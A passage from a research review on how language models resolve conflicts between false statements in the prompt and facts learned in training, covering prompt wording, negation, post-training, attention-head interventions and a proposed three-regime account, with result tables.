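Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement about the capital fixed and tried five endings. The gap between the highest and lowest share of remembered answers was 7 to 16 percentage points in the GPT-2 models, 90 in Pythia-12B and 95 in Qwen3-14B. (The abstract gives the largest effect as 80 points, but the body of the paper gives 95.) Qwen3-14B never preferred the remembered capital when the prompt ended with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but did so 95% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

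When the prompt simply repeated the sentence, "The capital of Poland is", Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer 71% of the time. GPT-2 small showed the reverse pattern, in which the question favoured memory and the repetition favoured copying. Perhaps Qwen3 treats a statement followed by a question as a test of reading comprehension. Word-for-word repetition doesn't always favour copying, and the heads that explain GPT-2's answers to one template may not explain another model's answers to the same template.

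Negating the false statement tests whether a model uses the statement's meaning. The smallest Pythia model tested preferred the false city on 96% of prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", and on 97% when "is" was changed to "is not". In Pythia-12B, the same change lowered the share from 51% to 9%. The small model copies the city even when the sentence denies the claim, so its false answers are not evidence that it treats the statement as true.

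### Text around the false statement

Irrelevant text can also change the answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's preference for the false city rose from 29% to 93%. Moving the plant text in front of the false statement, so that the question followed the statement directly, brought it down to 41%, so recency alone doesn't explain the copying. By contrast, true statements about the capitals of other countries, or a Wikipedia description of the country with the capital removed, generally made the false answer less common in the Pythia models.

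The plant text didn't have a consistent effect in other model families. It raised the share of false answers by 23 points in one Ministral-3 model and lowered it by 39 points in another. Repeating the false statement once more before the question was more reliable in Pythia, where models of every size then gave false answers 85% to 97% of the time.

A fluent paragraph elaborating on the falsehood made all 31 models give the false answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. The change was tiny in GPT-2 XL, which already gave the false answer 93% of the time, and largest in Qwen3-Base-8B, where the rate rose from 39% to 97%. Such a paragraph also made some heads in Gemma 2B switch roles, and whole attention and MLP blocks do the same. Li and colleagues removed these blocks one layer at a time and found that removing almost any of them made the true capital less likely on prompts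 without a false claim and more likely after a false paragraph.

### Post-training

Developers usually train a base model further so that it follows instructions or reasons at length. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after this post-training, always using plain text without chat formatting. Averaged over the six relations, the share of remembered answers fell by 13 points in Qwen3, rose by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3, and fell by 5 points in its Reasoning versions. Individual results varied far more. For book authors, post-training lowered the share by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 62 points in Ministral-3 8B Instruct.

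Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, made the same comparison in three smaller models and looked at the attention heads too. They used ParaConflict facts with single-token answers, most of them about athletes' sports. These are the shares of prompts on which the models gave the false answer:

| Model | One false sentence, base | One false sentence, instruction-tuned | False paragraph, base | False paragraph, instruction-tuned |
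|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made all three models much more resistant to a bare false sentence, but hardly more resistant to a false paragraph. For Qwen, Fouilhé and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. The two studies used different generations of Qwen, but wording may also contribute to the difference. Pandere and colleagues repeated the false sentence word for word, and the post-trained Qwen3-14B gave many remembered capitals with that form but none with the question form.

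Tuning changed the models' internals less than the change in their answers would suggest. Pandere and colleagues ranked heads by how much a small change in each would move the model between the two answers, and eight or nine of the top ten were the same before and after tuning. Replacing the outputs of the five heads that most favour the prompt with their average values lowered the share of false answers by 31 to 83 points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned ones. Doing the same to five random heads from the upper half of the network changed almost nothing on average. They conclude that tuning alters how strongly the same heads act rather than building a new mechanism. Methods that control a base model through its heads may therefore work on the tuned version, though the same scaling factor would not necessarily have the same effect. They tested no model larger than 4 billion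 parameters.

### Heads shared between relations

Yu and colleagues controlled answers about capitals by reversing a memory head, but reversing the same head failed on CounterFact, which suggests that each relation might need its own heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with 19 kinds of relation. They started each prompt with a true but irrelevant fact, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", and measured how much this fact shifted the model from "Beijing" toward "Tokyo".

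Write $M$ for the logit of the right answer minus that of the distracting one. The recovery from removing a set of heads is the share of the lost lead that comes back:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{distracted, heads removed}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}$$

If the distraction lowers the lead from 5 to 1 and removing the heads raises it to 3, then $R$ is 0.5. A value above 1 means that the intervention raises the lead above its value before the distraction.

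For each relation, Zheng and Shi searched for the 80 heads, out of 1,024, whose removal helped most. These heads gave an average recovery of 1.40 on their own relation. A single set of 80, found by searching all the relations together, did slightly better, at 1.46. When Zheng and Shi excluded this shared set and searched within a group of related relations, the heads they found still reached 0.96. Heads found for one relation also worked somewhat better on related relations than on unrelated ones. So the relations seem to share a core of heads that copy from the prompt, while the effect of other heads depends on the relation.

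The number of heads also matters. In the shared set, the top 20 heads gave a recovery of only 0.21, and the top 40 gave 0.72. This fits the small effect that Dotsinski and colleagues got from changing one or two heads in this model, but the comparison is indirect because a true fact about Japan doesn't contradict anything the model has stored about China.

### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, proposes that studies disagree because they test three different situations. In one earlier study, models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the contradicting document about 96% of the time. According to the proposal, a different factor matters most in each situation:

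1. The model sees a single document and a question. The quality of the document matters most.
2. The model has already committed to its own answer when the document contradicts it. How well the model knows the fact matters most.
3. The task indicates which source to use. The task then matters most, and it can reverse the other two effects.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works. The Wikipedia page views of each question's subject served as an estimate of how well the models had learned the fact. In the second situation, the conversation contained the model's earlier answer. In the third, 100 of the questions came with an instruction to use only the document or only the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often the models gave the document's false answer.

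| Model | Document alone, obscure facts | Document alone, well-known facts | After committing, obscure facts | After committing, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
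| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

One passage of the paper gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts after committing, but the paper's table lists that as the rate for obscure facts. When told to use only the document, every model followed the document essentially every time.

The capitals experiments don't fit the first situation. They present one false statement and a question before the model has committed to an answer, so the country's frequency should matter little. Yet Pythia-12B gave the capital learned in training for 11% of the rarest countries and 75% of the most frequent ones. Llama 4 Maverick is also an exception in Jeripity Venkata's data. The other four models follow a lone document so consistently that any effect of familiarity would be hard to see. Committing to an answer may bring the influence of the document and of training close enough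 to equal for familiarity to have a visible effect, in which case the first two situations would differ only in degree.

The claim about document quality rests on earlier studies, since Jeripity Venkata didn't vary document quality. The fluent false paragraphs support the claim, because they made the false answer more common in all 31 models. But text about plant cells had much the same effect in the larger Pythia models, and the quality of the evidence can't explain that.

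The evidence for the third situation is stronger. *Task Matters* (2025), on which this part of the proposal builds, also found that conflicts do little harm on tasks that require little knowledge but substantial harm on tasks that require a lot. But "Of course" doesn't specify which source to trust, and it changed Qwen3-14B's answers as much as an explicit instruction changed GPT-5.5's. If such cues count as part of the task, the proposal can't be used to predict the effect of a new wording. It also doesn't cover word-for-word repetition. In GPT-2 small, the share of factual answers is either 5% or roughly 50% depending on whether the wording is repeated exactly, although the false statement stays the same.
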